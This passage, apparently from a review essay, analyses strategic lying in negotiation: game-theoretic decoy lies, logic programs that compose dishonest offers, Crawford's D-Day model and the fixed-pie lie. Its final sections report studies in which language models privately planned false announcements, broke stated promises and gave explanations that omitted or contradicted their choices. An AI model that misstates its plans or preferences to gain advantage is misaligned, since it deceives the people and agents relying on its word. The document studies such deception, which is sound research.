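- Agent 2: (1 − q)(8 − 2) − 2q = 6 − 8q

Honest agents agree on q = 1/2, and each gains 2.

Agent 1 now falsely claims that it would be satisfied either by its real goal or by having the white block alone in slot 2. Achieving this alternative by itself would cost agent 1 6, so its goal now seems to be worth 6, not 8. Its apparent utility becomes q(6 − 2) − (1 − q)2, or 6q − 2. Setting this equal to agent 2's utility of 6 − 8q gives q = 4/7. Both agents then appear to gain 10/7, or about 1.43, but agent 1 really gains 18/7, or about 2.57. The lie raises agent 1's utility by 4/7 and lowers agent 2's by the same amount.

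Declaring a false alternative wins agent 1 a better deal because the agents are bargaining over the odds of the lottery. When agent 1 seems to gain less from winning, the protocol compensates it with a higher chance of winning. The agents never carry out the false alternative, because achieving agent 1's real goal together takes both of them less work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this lie an "interference decoy". It works even without a shared subgoal, as long as the false alternative would take less work than the real goal for agent 1 alone but more work for the two agents together.

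The figure of 4/7 does not quite follow from the paper's own rule, which maximises the product of the apparent utilities. Setting those utilities, 6q − 2 and 6 − 8q, equal gives q = 4/7, but maximising their product gives q = 13/24. The two rules agree in the task-oriented domains because the apparent saving to be divided is fixed, whereas here the apparent total changes with q. Agent 1 still benefits from lying under the product rule, but its gain is then about 2.33.

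A false alternative can also backfire if agent 1 knows too little about agent 2 or the available plans. If the alternative had required less total work from the two agents, they might have carried it out whenever agent 1 won the lottery, and agent 1 would have worked for something it did not want. A buyer takes a similar risk when it says that a cheaper substitute would suit it just as well. The claim may win it better terms on the component, but the supplier may deliver the substitute instead.

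### Protocols that make truth the best strategy

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote for engineers at different companies who would have to agree on how their agents negotiate. No company can control what another builds into its agents, but the companies can together choose rules under which a lying agent gains nothing. Economists call rules incentive compatible if an agent can do no better than tell the truth when the other agent does. Designers then do not need to work out what other agents are hiding or build agents that hide things themselves.

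The best results are for concave domains. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) showed that no combination of lies benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals when letters travel on roads without loops. The 1996 theory extends this to every concave domain with two agents. For the farm and the school, the designers would only need to replace pure deals with all-or-nothing deals. Honest agents would do just as well on average, since each still expects to save 3, although on any given day one of them does all the work.

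In subadditive domains that are not concave, all-or-nothing deals prevent agents from gaining by hiding tasks, and a penalty deters them from declaring phantom tasks. Telling the truth is then the best strategy only if agents cannot create decoy tasks. This condition is hard to meet with software agents, which can probably generate a plausible database query or message as easily as a postman can write a letter.

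For state-oriented domains with private goals, Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct any protocol that makes telling the truth the best strategy. They also studied an easier case, in which agents know each other's goals and how much work each agent would need to achieve its goal alone, but not how much the other agent values its goal. An agent that claims its goal is worth little gets a smaller share of the work, but if both claim too little, they may fail to agree on a plan that would have helped them both.

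When both agents claim that their goals are not worth achieving alone, a strict protocol ends the negotiation, while a tolerant one lets it continue. Suppose a joint plan takes 10 units of work, either agent would need 8 to achieve its goal alone, and each goal is worth 6. Under the strict protocol, honest agents get nothing, although together they could have gained 2. Under the tolerant protocol, they share the work equally and gain 1 each. But if agent 1 declares that its goal is worth 6, agent 2 can declare that its own is worth 4 and do only 4 units of the work, provided the plan can be divided that way. Agent 2 then gains 2 and agent 1 gains nothing.

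Zlotkin and Rosenschein say they can construct a truth-inducing protocol for private worths, but they later acknowledge that these protocols do not make truth the best strategy. An agent does better to declare a worth just high enough to keep an agreement possible. Such understatement can still lead to an efficient deal when both goals are worth achieving alone. Each agent can then declare a worth equal to the cost of achieving its goal alone, and neither can do better by declaring something else.

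These theorems assume two agents that both know the cost function and a protocol that acts on their declarations, so they do not apply to remarks the protocol ignores. In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein later studied lying among more than two agents.

### Agents that compute which lies to tell

Zlotkin and Rosenschein identify lies that win an agent a better deal. *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents*, by Sakama, Son and Pontelli, adds a general method for composing dishonest proposals, using abductive logic programs. A logic program contains rules such as "the price is low if the customer is a student". An abductive program also contains hypotheses, which can be added to the rules to reach a desired conclusion. For example, a seller can suppose that a customer is a student and check whether this would justify a low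 price.

The programmer gives the agent a list of lies that it may tell and a list of bullshit, which again means statements that it believes neither true nor false. The agent then composes a proposal as follows:

1. It treats the listed statements as additional hypotheses. It also makes optional any rule whose conclusion contradicts a lie, because the program would otherwise contradict itself.
2. It ranks its own rules and ordinary hypotheses above bullshit, and bullshit above lies.
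3. It adds the outcome it wants as a requirement and searches for a consistent set of beliefs that satisfies it.
4. It builds a proposal from that set, stating the outcome, what it assumes about the other agent, and whatever information it chooses to reveal.

Sakama, Son and Pontelli illustrate this with the sale of a camera. The seller has camera A, whose quality it does not know, and camera B, which it knows is poor. It gives a low price to students and to anyone who pays cash for a bargain item such as B. Its lowest price is for cash customers who join its mailing list. The buyer is not a student but can pay cash. It will buy only a good camera, at the low or the lowest price.

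The seller first offers A at the student price and claims that A is good, which is bullshit. The buyer replies that it is not a student, so the seller looks for another way to reach a low price. Its rules allow a low price for B if the buyer pays cash. Another rule implies that B is poor, but that rule is now optional because it contradicts a listed lie. The seller drops it and adds the lie that B is good, and then has a consistent set of beliefs to support its offer.

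The lie is necessary for the sale because the buyer can accept a proposal only if the seller has stated everything about the product that the buyer would otherwise have to assume. If the seller left out the claim about quality, the buyer could keep negotiating but could not accept.

The buyer then asks for the lowest price, and the seller offers it on condition that the buyer joins the mailing list. The buyer accepts and says that it would like to join, although it does not want to. Misrepresenting its intention gets the buyer a lower price. Sakama, Son and Pontelli classify the statement as bullshit because the buyer's program contains no belief about whether it will be on the list. The program represents joining as a plain fact and has no operator for intention. The later logic of dishonesty has such an operator, and the buyer's statement would be a lie under it because agents in that logic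 always know their own intentions.

Neither agent does as well as it expects. The seller gets its least favourite price and a subscriber who does not want the subscription, while the buyer gets a poor camera. The model ranks prices but does not measure losses, so it cannot show which agent loses more.

An agent's strategy, not its ranking of beliefs alone, determines whether it is honest whenever it can be. An agent with what Sakama, Son and Pontelli call a deliberate strategy always responds from one of its most preferred sets of beliefs, so it makes dishonest statements only as a last resort. A seller with this strategy would have offered camera A without praising it. Such an agent may settle for a worse outcome than it could have reached by lying, or reject a proposal that a lie would have let it pursue.

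In this model, adding dishonest statements never removes an honest option, because every set of beliefs that could support a proposal before still can. It may also make new sets available. Lying looks less risky than it would be in practice, because nobody checks the statements or punishes false ones. Some agents add what the other side says about itself or its product to their own programs. After accepting, such a buyer would store as a fact the seller's claim that camera B is good.

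## Why would the other side believe a stated intention?

An agent has good reason to believe a stated plan if the speaker would want to be believed only when the plan is real. The buyer's announcement of twelve orders does not meet this condition, because a buyer planning a single order would also want the discount. A supplier may still act on the announcement, either because enough buyers are sincere or because the supplier takes messages at face value. Property 3 of Panzarasa and Jennings's model allows the supplier's belief to be false but does not explain why the supplier would form it.

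Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. Unlike a declaration in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's protocols, cheap talk can affect the outcome only by changing what the listener chooses to do.

### When the two sides are opponents

In 1944 the Allies could invade France at Calais or in Normandy. They placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) uses this example to model how an agent misrepresents its intentions to an enemy. He treats the fake army as roughly cheap talk, since faking an army costs far less than raising one.

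In his model, a sender announces one of two actions, attacking Calais (U) or attacking Normandy (D), and then the sender and a receiver act at the same time. The receiver can defend Normandy (L) or Calais (R). The table shows the sender's gain, which equals the receiver's loss.

| | Receiver plays L | Receiver plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Sender plays U | a | 0 |
| Sender plays D | 0 | 1 |

The number a is greater than 1, because an undefended Calais would be the easier target.

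Suppose first that both players are fully rational and ignore the message. If the receiver plays L with probability q, the sender expects aq from U and 1 − q from D. If one of these were higher, the sender would always choose that action and the receiver would always defend against it. The two must therefore be equal in equilibrium, so q = 1/(1 + a). Likewise, if the sender plays U with probability p, the receiver expects to lose ap by playing L and 1 − p by playing R, so p is also 1/(1 + a). The sender's expected payoff is a/(1 + a). If a is 1.4, the sender plays U about 42% of the time, the receiver plays L equally often, and the sender expects about 0.58.

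*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) explains why letting the sender speak changes nothing. If the receiver could learn anything about the sender's plan from the message, it would use that to do better. Whatever the receiver gains, the sender loses, so the sender would prefer a message that reveals nothing. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore ignores the message.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whatever the speaker intends by it. A sender can therefore lie many times to a receiver that ignores every message, but it cannot deceive that receiver.

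### Liars, Truthtellers, Believers and Inverters

D-Day raises two puzzles. The Germans seem to have trusted a message that the Allies could easily have faked. And if the Allies expected the trick to work, they could have feinted at Normandy and attacked Calais, the more valuable target.

Crawford explains both by supposing that some players follow simple rules. The simplest receiver believes every message. A sender that expects such a receiver lies to it, a receiver that expects a liar assumes the opposite of what it hears, and a sender that expects this response tells the truth. Further steps repeat the same behaviour, so there are only four kinds of rule-follower:

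- **Liars** say D and play U.
- **Truthtellers** say U and play U.
- **Believers** play R when they hear U, and L when they hear D.
- **Inverters** play L when they hear U, and R when they hear D.

The remaining players are sophisticated. They cannot see which kind of player they face, but they know how common each kind is and choose their best response.

Suppose a is 1.4, and 60% of senders are Liars, 20% are Truthtellers and 20% are sophisticated. Suppose also that 45% of receivers are Believers, 15% are Inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Sophisticated receivers play R whatever they hear, for reasons given below. A sophisticated sender then has four options.

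| Sender says | Sender plays | Receivers it beats | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | D | Believers and sophisticated receivers | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| D | U | Believers | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| D | D | Inverters and sophisticated receivers | 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 |
| U | U | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 |

The sender does best by saying U and playing D, which corresponds to feinting at Calais and landing in Normandy. Its payoff is 0.85, compared with the 0.58 it would expect if every player were sophisticated.

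A sophisticated receiver that hears U knows that the sender is equally likely to be a Truthteller, which will play U, or a sophisticated sender, which will play D. The receiver would lose 0.70 on average by playing L and only 0.50 by playing R, so it plays R. If it hears D, the sender must be a Liar and will play U, so the receiver loses nothing by playing R. The sophisticated receiver accepts a loss to the sophisticated sender to avoid a larger loss against Truthtellers.

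Sobel's definition of deception supports this reading if one treats the sender's plan as the fact in question. He counts a message as deceptive if another available message would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. When a sophisticated sender plans D and says U, a sophisticated receiver is unsure which of the two actions the sender plans. If the sender had said D, the receiver would have been certain that it planned U, which is further from the truth, so saying U does not deceive this receiver. It does deceive a Believer, which would have got the plan right if the sender had said D.

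The Believers pay for most of this. They lose 1.04 on average, compared with 0.28 for the Inverters and 0.20 for the sophisticated receivers.

In his 2001 presentation of the model, Crawford gives the conditions for this result. If a is 1.4, Believers are three times as common as Inverters, and Liars are three times as common as Truthtellers, the result holds when Believers make up less than 58% of receivers and sophisticated players make up less than 26% of senders. If Believers are more common than that, the sophisticated sender says D and plays U, because fooling only the Believers at 1.4 each is worth more than beating both them and the sophisticated receivers at 1 each. In his 2019 lecture, Crawford claims that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated senders trying for the larger payoff. His earlier conditions do allow it, although he considered such a high share of Believers less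 realistic.

Sophisticated players protect the others when there are enough of them. Suppose that 80% of each side is sophisticated, with 15% Liars and 5% Truthtellers among the senders, and 15% Believers and 5% Inverters among the receivers. The sophisticated receivers can randomise to offset the Believers and Inverters, playing L 46% of the time after hearing U and 33% of the time after hearing D. Receivers as a whole then play L 42% of the time after either message. The sophisticated senders likewise randomise so that 42% of the senders of each message play U. Every type of sender then expects to gain 0.58 and every type of receiver expects to lose 0.58, so nobody can profit from the Believers' naivety.

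Crawford suggests that populations would drift towards this state. When sophisticated players are rare, they do better than the rest, so their share grows until the advantage disappears. The remaining rule-followers then do just as well, so they survive. Populations of software agents may take a while to reach this state, since a designer can easily build a Believer, such as the camera buyer that adds the seller's claims to its own program.

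A true statement can also deceive. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford retells, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the terrible Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick to scare him onto the main road, chooses the Huarong Road, and is caught. Kongming honestly signaled his position, and this worked because Cao Cao was an Inverter, someone who assumes the opposite of what he is told.

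Some evidence suggests that real people start from the literal meaning of a message. In an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that Crawford describes, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, but the sender wanted a choice 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version. When the difference was 2, a fully rational receiver would have ignored the report and always chosen 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but they reported higher numbers when the true number was higher, and receivers trusted the reports more than they should have. The reports were about a fact, not a plan, so the experiment supports Crawford's assumption about how people read messages more than it supports his account of D-Day.

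### When interests partly coincide

Negotiators are rarely pure opponents. The buyer and the supplier both prefer a sale to no sale, which gives them something to communicate about. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Two tests help to decide when a statement about one's own plan is credible:

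- A statement is **self-committing** if a speaker that expects the listener to believe it then has an incentive to carry out the plan.
- A statement is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

| Statement | Self-committing | Self-signalling |
|---|---|---|
| "I will collect the goods at the north depot", when both sides want to meet | Yes | Yes |
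| "I will hunt stag", in the game described below | Yes | No |
| "I will order every month", from a buyer that needs twelve units | Yes | No |
| "I will order every month", from a buyer that needs one unit | No | No |
| "I will play U", in Crawford's game | No | No |

The depot statement passes both tests because a buyer going to the south depot doesn't want to send the supplier north. In Crawford's game, if the sender announced U and the receiver believed it, the sender would do better to play D.

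The two tests give different results in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the version associated with the game theorist Robert Aumann, each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both prefer to hunt stag together, but stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability p expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hare, so stag is better only if p is more than 7/8.

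If a hunter says "I will hunt stag" and expects his partner to believe him, he should keep his word, because he would get 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting hare. The statement is therefore self-committing. But a hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants his partner to choose stag, because that gives him 8 instead of 7. He would say the same thing, so the statement is not self-signalling. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would still lead both hunters to choose stag. As *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes the disagreement, Farrell held that the listener should believe a self-committing statement, while Aumann required it to be self-signalling as well.

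Whether a stated intention is credible seems to depend largely on whether the speaker has already decided. A hunter who speaks first and then chooses can reason that his partner will believe him, and that stag is now his own best choice. His statement helps create the intention it reports. A hunter who has already settled on hare gains from saying "stag" whatever happens, so Aumann's objection fully applies to him. Self-signalling is therefore the more relevant test for misrepresented intentions.

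The buyer's announcement fails that test, since buyers of both kinds want the supplier to believe it. If all of them make it, the supplier learns nothing from hearing it. Even so, a fully rational supplier may grant the discount. Let h be the share of buyers that will really order twelve times. Suppose that these buyers go elsewhere if the supplier insists on 100, while buyers that want one unit pay it. Using the earlier figures, the supplier's average earnings per buyer are:

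- With the discount: 100h − 10(1 − h)
- Without the discount: 10(1 − h)

The discount pays if h is more than 1/6. If half the buyers are sincere, the supplier earns 45 per buyer with the discount and 5 without it.

In that case the supplier knows that half of the announcements are false and grants the discount anyway. It is right about the odds, but each insincere buyer still gains at its expense. By Sobel's definition, such a buyer deceives the supplier, because the truth would have given the supplier a more accurate belief. Sobel notes that such deception can persist in equilibrium when the speaker has private information.

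The example also shows that a lie about a plan can benefit the liar without producing the full belief that appears in Property 4. The supplier considers the chance that this buyer intends twelve orders high enough to justify the discount, but never fully believes it.

### Agents that reason about each other's reasoning

Crawford's rule-followers differ in how many steps ahead they think, and computer scientists have built negotiating agents that differ in the same way. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about another's beliefs, goals and intentions. An agent with zero-order theory of mind learns only from what its partner does. A first-order agent also considers what its partner wants and believes. A second-order agent considers what its partner will conclude about it, so it can choose its actions to shape that conclusion.

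*Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) compared such agents in Colored Trails, a board game designed for research on negotiation. Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 tiles in five colours. Each player has four coloured chips and a secret goal at least three steps away, and has to hand in a chip of the matching colour to enter a tile. A player earns 100 points for every step towards its goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for every unused chip. The players take turns proposing how to redistribute the chips until one accepts or withdraws. Both may gain from a trade because they usually need different colours, but they also compete for spare chips.

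The agents benefited only a little from first-order theory of mind but greatly from second-order theory of mind, because it let them work out what their offers would reveal about their interests. De Weerd and colleagues then had people negotiate against the agents. The participants began to use second-order reasoning on their own when the agent they faced was capable of it.

How much theory of mind helps depends on the setting. De Weerd and colleagues cite a simpler bargaining simulation in which it helped only marginally. In their own earlier simulations of single-offer negotiations, agents gained nothing from going beyond second-order reasoning. When a negotiation is highly predictable, an agent can learn most of what it needs by watching its partner's behaviour.

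An agent can mislead its partner in this game without making any statement. Brok (2023), in *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, describes a second-order agent that can get 300 points with the chips it has. It offers to swap a purple chip for an orange one, although the trade would not improve its score. Its partner, a first-order agent, assumes that agents only offer trades they hope to gain from. It looks for goals that would make the swap worthwhile, finds two, and rules out the real one. The second-order agent made the offer because it expected to gain from its partner's next move, perhaps a better counter-offer.

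Brok does not count this as a lie, because an offer is a commitment that becomes final if the partner accepts it. To make lying possible, he lets agents send a message naming one of the twelve possible goal tiles as their own. Such a message is cheap talk about a goal rather than a plan. Brok reserves the word "lying" for second-order agents, because only they can intend the partner to hold a false belief about what they themselves believe, so a first-order agent that names the wrong tile is misleading its partner but not lying.

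Brok then compared agents that could name a false goal with agents that could name only their real one. Overall, the honest agents did just as well. An agent's order of theory of mind mattered more than whether it could lie or whether the agents could send messages at all. Brok leaves open that lying might help under more specific conditions. One plausible reason it did not help on average is that a deceived partner in Colored Trails offers chips that suit the false goal, and these may be useless for the real one. The buyer does not have this problem, because the discount is worth the same to it whatever the supplier believes.

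Alon's *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* reports that theory of mind, the ability to model what others think and want, can lead to manipulation, and that too much of it makes agents see hidden motives that are not there. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a defence for agents that cannot out-think their opponents. Such an agent watches for behaviour that does not fit its model of the opponent, so it can notice that something is wrong without working out what the opponent is doing. It then switches to a policy that would hurt the opponent, and this threat deters deception. In simulations of one game with opposed interests and one with mixed interests, the defence reduced exploitation by more sophisticated opponents and made the outcomes more equal.

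All these agents have theory of mind because their designers programmed it in. Experiments with learned agents and language models test whether deception also appears without that programming.

### Exploiting people who share information honestly

Human negotiators tend to tell each other honestly what they want, expect the same in return, and look for a fair division. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) analyses how a purely self-interested agent could take advantage of this. The lies it studies are about preferences rather than plans, but they work because the listener assumes the speaker follows the same norms.

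Their example is a basket of three apples and three oranges. A man values every fruit at $5. A woman values each apple at $10 and does not want oranges. If both are honest, she can take two apples and he can take the rest, which gives each of them $20. If she instead claims to like all fruit equally, a deal in which she takes the apples and he takes the oranges appears to give each of them $15. She actually gets $30, while he gets $5 less than under the honest deal and thinks they split everything evenly.

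The liar in this game has to learn what the other side wants while revealing little about itself, then announce the false preferences that get it the most from a deal the other side will consider fair and efficient. When the liar already knows how the other side ranks the issues, and there is an equal amount to divide on each, the best lie is to claim the same ranking. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie. It fits the common human bias of assuming from the start that the other side wants exactly what you want.

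Suppose two sides negotiate over five divisible issues, worth from 1 to 5 points to each side, and rank them in opposite orders. Honest negotiators could get 10.5 points each. A liar who claims to have the other side's ranking can get 12.75 and leave the other side with 7.5. Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 combinations of rankings for five issues. When the issues were divisible, the lie always helped the liar unless the two sides really had the same ranking, in which case it made no difference. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, the lie sometimes gained nothing but never left the liar worse off.

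Lying is harder when the liar does not know what the other side wants. The liar has to ask, and conversational norms oblige it to reveal something about itself in return. If it claims too early to like apples best, it may discover that the other side likes them least. It then has to accept apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied. Gratch and colleagues simulated a liar that copied each preference the other side revealed, and compared it with an honest agent and an agent that made the least helpful statements it could, varying the number of questions from one to ten. Copying worked best once the other side had revealed its full ranking, but the honest agent did best at some intermediate points.

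They also tested whether people would accept the resulting deals. They asked 75 people recruited online to imagine dividing a basket of fruit with an opponent. Everyone received the same offer, and only the opponent's stated preferences differed.

| What the opponent said | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the participant's preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
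| Stated its real preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| Asked questions but revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

The honest opponent did worse because people could see that it was keeping more than its share. They trusted the liar about as much as they trusted the honest opponent, so they did not seem to notice the lie. But the groups were small, and the participants had no real fruit or money at stake.

Gratch and colleagues assume that the listener is truthful and passive, but a more active listener could test the other side's claims. The man could propose the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and the woman takes the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she would have no reason to object.

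## Do artificial agents misstate their intentions without being told to?

Language models often announce one action and take another, even when nobody has told them to deceive. In experiments published in 2026, they often wrote beforehand that they would break their word. But the experimenters had told them to maximise their own payoffs, and how often they broke their word varied greatly from game to game. Breaking an announcement sometimes helped everybody, and some agents that made false promises had no means of keeping them.

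### A short history

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide a few items by exchanging messages. The agents first imitated human dialogues and then practised against each other for points. Some began to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could later give it up in return for something they wanted. Nobody had programmed them to do this, though they were misrepresenting their preferences rather than their plans.

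Plans are easier to check in Diplomacy, a board game whose players negotiate freely and then reveal their moves all at once. Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero (2022) based its messages on the moves it was planning, which its designers hoped would keep it largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there.

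Also in 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind let Diplomacy agents agree on contracts about their moves. Agents that could make contracts did better than those that could not, but they were vulnerable to agents that accepted a contract and then broke it. The researchers had designed these agents to break contracts, so the experiment mainly shows what an agent can gain from a false agreement. The contract-breakers lost most of their advantage when other agents punished them, for example by working to lower their scores afterwards.

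### Promises that experimenters made for the models

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models from six companies in games where announcements carried no penalty and were not binding.

| Game | Choice | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (each dish costs 2 or 8) |
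| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going: 10 if fewer than half go, otherwise −5. Staying: 0 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteering: 0. Not volunteering: 1 if somebody else volunteers, otherwise −5 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The player's own catch, or 0 if the group catches more than 3 fish per player |
| Public goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all the tokens given |
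| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 × the player's own effort |

The experimenters assigned each model an announcement, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. This let them test every model in the same roughly 750 situations, in groups of three to five players. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

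On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, 29.4%. Group size made almost no difference.

The experimenters paired each situation with every announcement the model could have made. A model that ignored what it had announced and considered only the others' announcements would therefore break its own announcement 50% of the time in the two-option games and 83% of the time in the six-option games, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini broke its announcements at exactly these rates in every game and at all three group sizes. The overall average of 56.6% is not far below 66.7%, so most of the models seem to have given their announcements little weight.

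A model that rarely breaks its word is not necessarily honest. Qwen3-30B kept its word most often, but it also missed many changes that would have helped it without harming anyone. In the weakest-link game, it missed such a change in about 80% of situations.

These results concern promise-keeping more than lying. Sakama and colleagues define lying as communicating something one believes to be false, but these models had communicated nothing and had only read that they had made an announcement.

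### Who gains from a broken promise

Breaking a promise can benefit everyone. In one of the paper's examples, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One player has announced that it will catch two fish, and the others each announced four. If they all keep their word, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing, but if the first player catches only one fish, the lake survives.

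Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures from stated intentions by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming that the others kept their word. They then measured how often models made each kind of departure when they had the opportunity.

| Kind of departure | Player's payoff | Group's welfare | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
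| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

They take the gap between the first two rates as a sign that most models are less willing to gain at others' expense. This probably gives the models too much credit. In the weakest-link game, for example, a player that has announced an effort of 5 when the lowest effort among the others is 2 would lose 4 by keeping its word. Cutting its effort to 1 would earn it 1 and hurt the group, so this counts as a selfish opportunity. But cutting its effort to 2 would earn it 2 and hurt nobody, so a model that does this passes up the selfish opportunity without giving up anything.

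The diner's dilemma is a better test of restraint, because a player can profit from breaking its word only by raising everyone's bill. Five of the nine models switched from the cheap dish to the expensive one at every opportunity. Four of those five also gave less than they had announced in almost every public-goods situation where they could.

### What the models wrote about their promises

The models gave a brief explanation with each choice. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. Half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". The other 16% used words like "lie" or "break promise", or included strategic reasoning, for instance about whether others would also deviate.

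The paper concludes that most of the models broke promises without expressing awareness of it, but its counts support this less clearly. Only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change in more than half of their explanations. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, while Qwen3-235B left it out of 19%.

The announcement was in the prompt, so a short explanation that omits it is also weak evidence that the model had overlooked it. Explanations also do not always match the choices they accompany. In one case, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch no fish and argued that it should keep this promise, but then caught five.

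### Recording the plan before the announcement

When an agent announces one action and later takes another, an observer can't tell whether it lied or changed its mind without a record of its plan from before the announcement.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, made such a record. They used the same six games but let the models write their own announcements. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in groups of five that played ten rounds together. Each round had three stages:

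1. Each agent privately wrote down which action it planned to take, what it would announce and how it might react to the others.
2. The agents made their announcements in turn, and each could see the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness. They received their own ratings again before the next round.

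Applied to the buyer, the method separates four cases.

| Private plan | Announcement | Orders placed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve | Twelve | Twelve | Sincere, and kept its word |
| One | Twelve | One | Planned to mislead, and did |
| Twelve | Twelve | One | Sincere, but changed its mind |
| One | Twelve | Twelve | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues describe an agent in the last row as one that planned to lie but then did what it had announced. The agent may instead have honestly revised its plan in response to the earlier announcements, then announced the new plan. This pattern made up 22% of Claude's choices in the El Farol game, where the best choice depends on how many others go to the bar.

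Each model played each game in 20 groups made up only of that model, which gave 1,000 choices for each combination of model and game. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of announcements that the agents broke. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that they had already planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
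| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all 18 combinations, the agents broke 49% of their announcements and had planned 79% of those breaks. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 almost always planned to mislead. In the volunteer's dilemma, it kept its word most of the time, and when it broke it, it had usually announced its real plan and then done something else. For example, a player may offer to volunteer, hear several others offer too, and decide it isn't needed. Without the private plans, researchers would have seen only a difference in how often GPT-5.2 broke its word in the two games.

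### False announcements that gained nothing

A planned false announcement is not always selfish. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 that players get when everybody orders the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 agents also acted against nearly all their announcements, but they ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2.00. An older model, Llama 3.3, had behaved like Llama 4 in the one-shot experiment, ordering the cheap dish whenever it read that it had announced the expensive one.

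The Llama agents did worse in the El Farol game, where they usually announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. They earned almost nothing, although two of the five could have gone each time and earned 10 each. They misrepresented their intentions, because they had written down one plan and announced another. But this was not opportunism, since they gained nothing at anyone's expense.

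Other false announcements look like failed attempts to exploit the group. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements and every one of them lost 5. That loss occurs only when nobody volunteers, so nearly all of them must have promised to volunteer and then left it to the others.

### What raised and lowered the rates

The agents broke their word least in the weakest-link game, where they had least to gain from it. A player that chooses an effort of 3 earns 3 as long as nobody chooses less. It gains nothing if the others choose more, so it has no reason to encourage them by exaggerating its own effort. Claude's perfect record in this game is therefore weak evidence of its honesty.

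In the diner's dilemma, by contrast, ordering the expensive dish earns a player 3.8 more than ordering the cheap one, whatever the others do. A player also saves 1.2 for each other player that orders the cheap dish. A player that plans to order the expensive dish therefore has a reason to announce the cheap one if it thinks the others might follow its example. "I will order the cheap dish" fails both tests for credible statements described earlier, just as "I will order every month" does when a buyer needs one unit.

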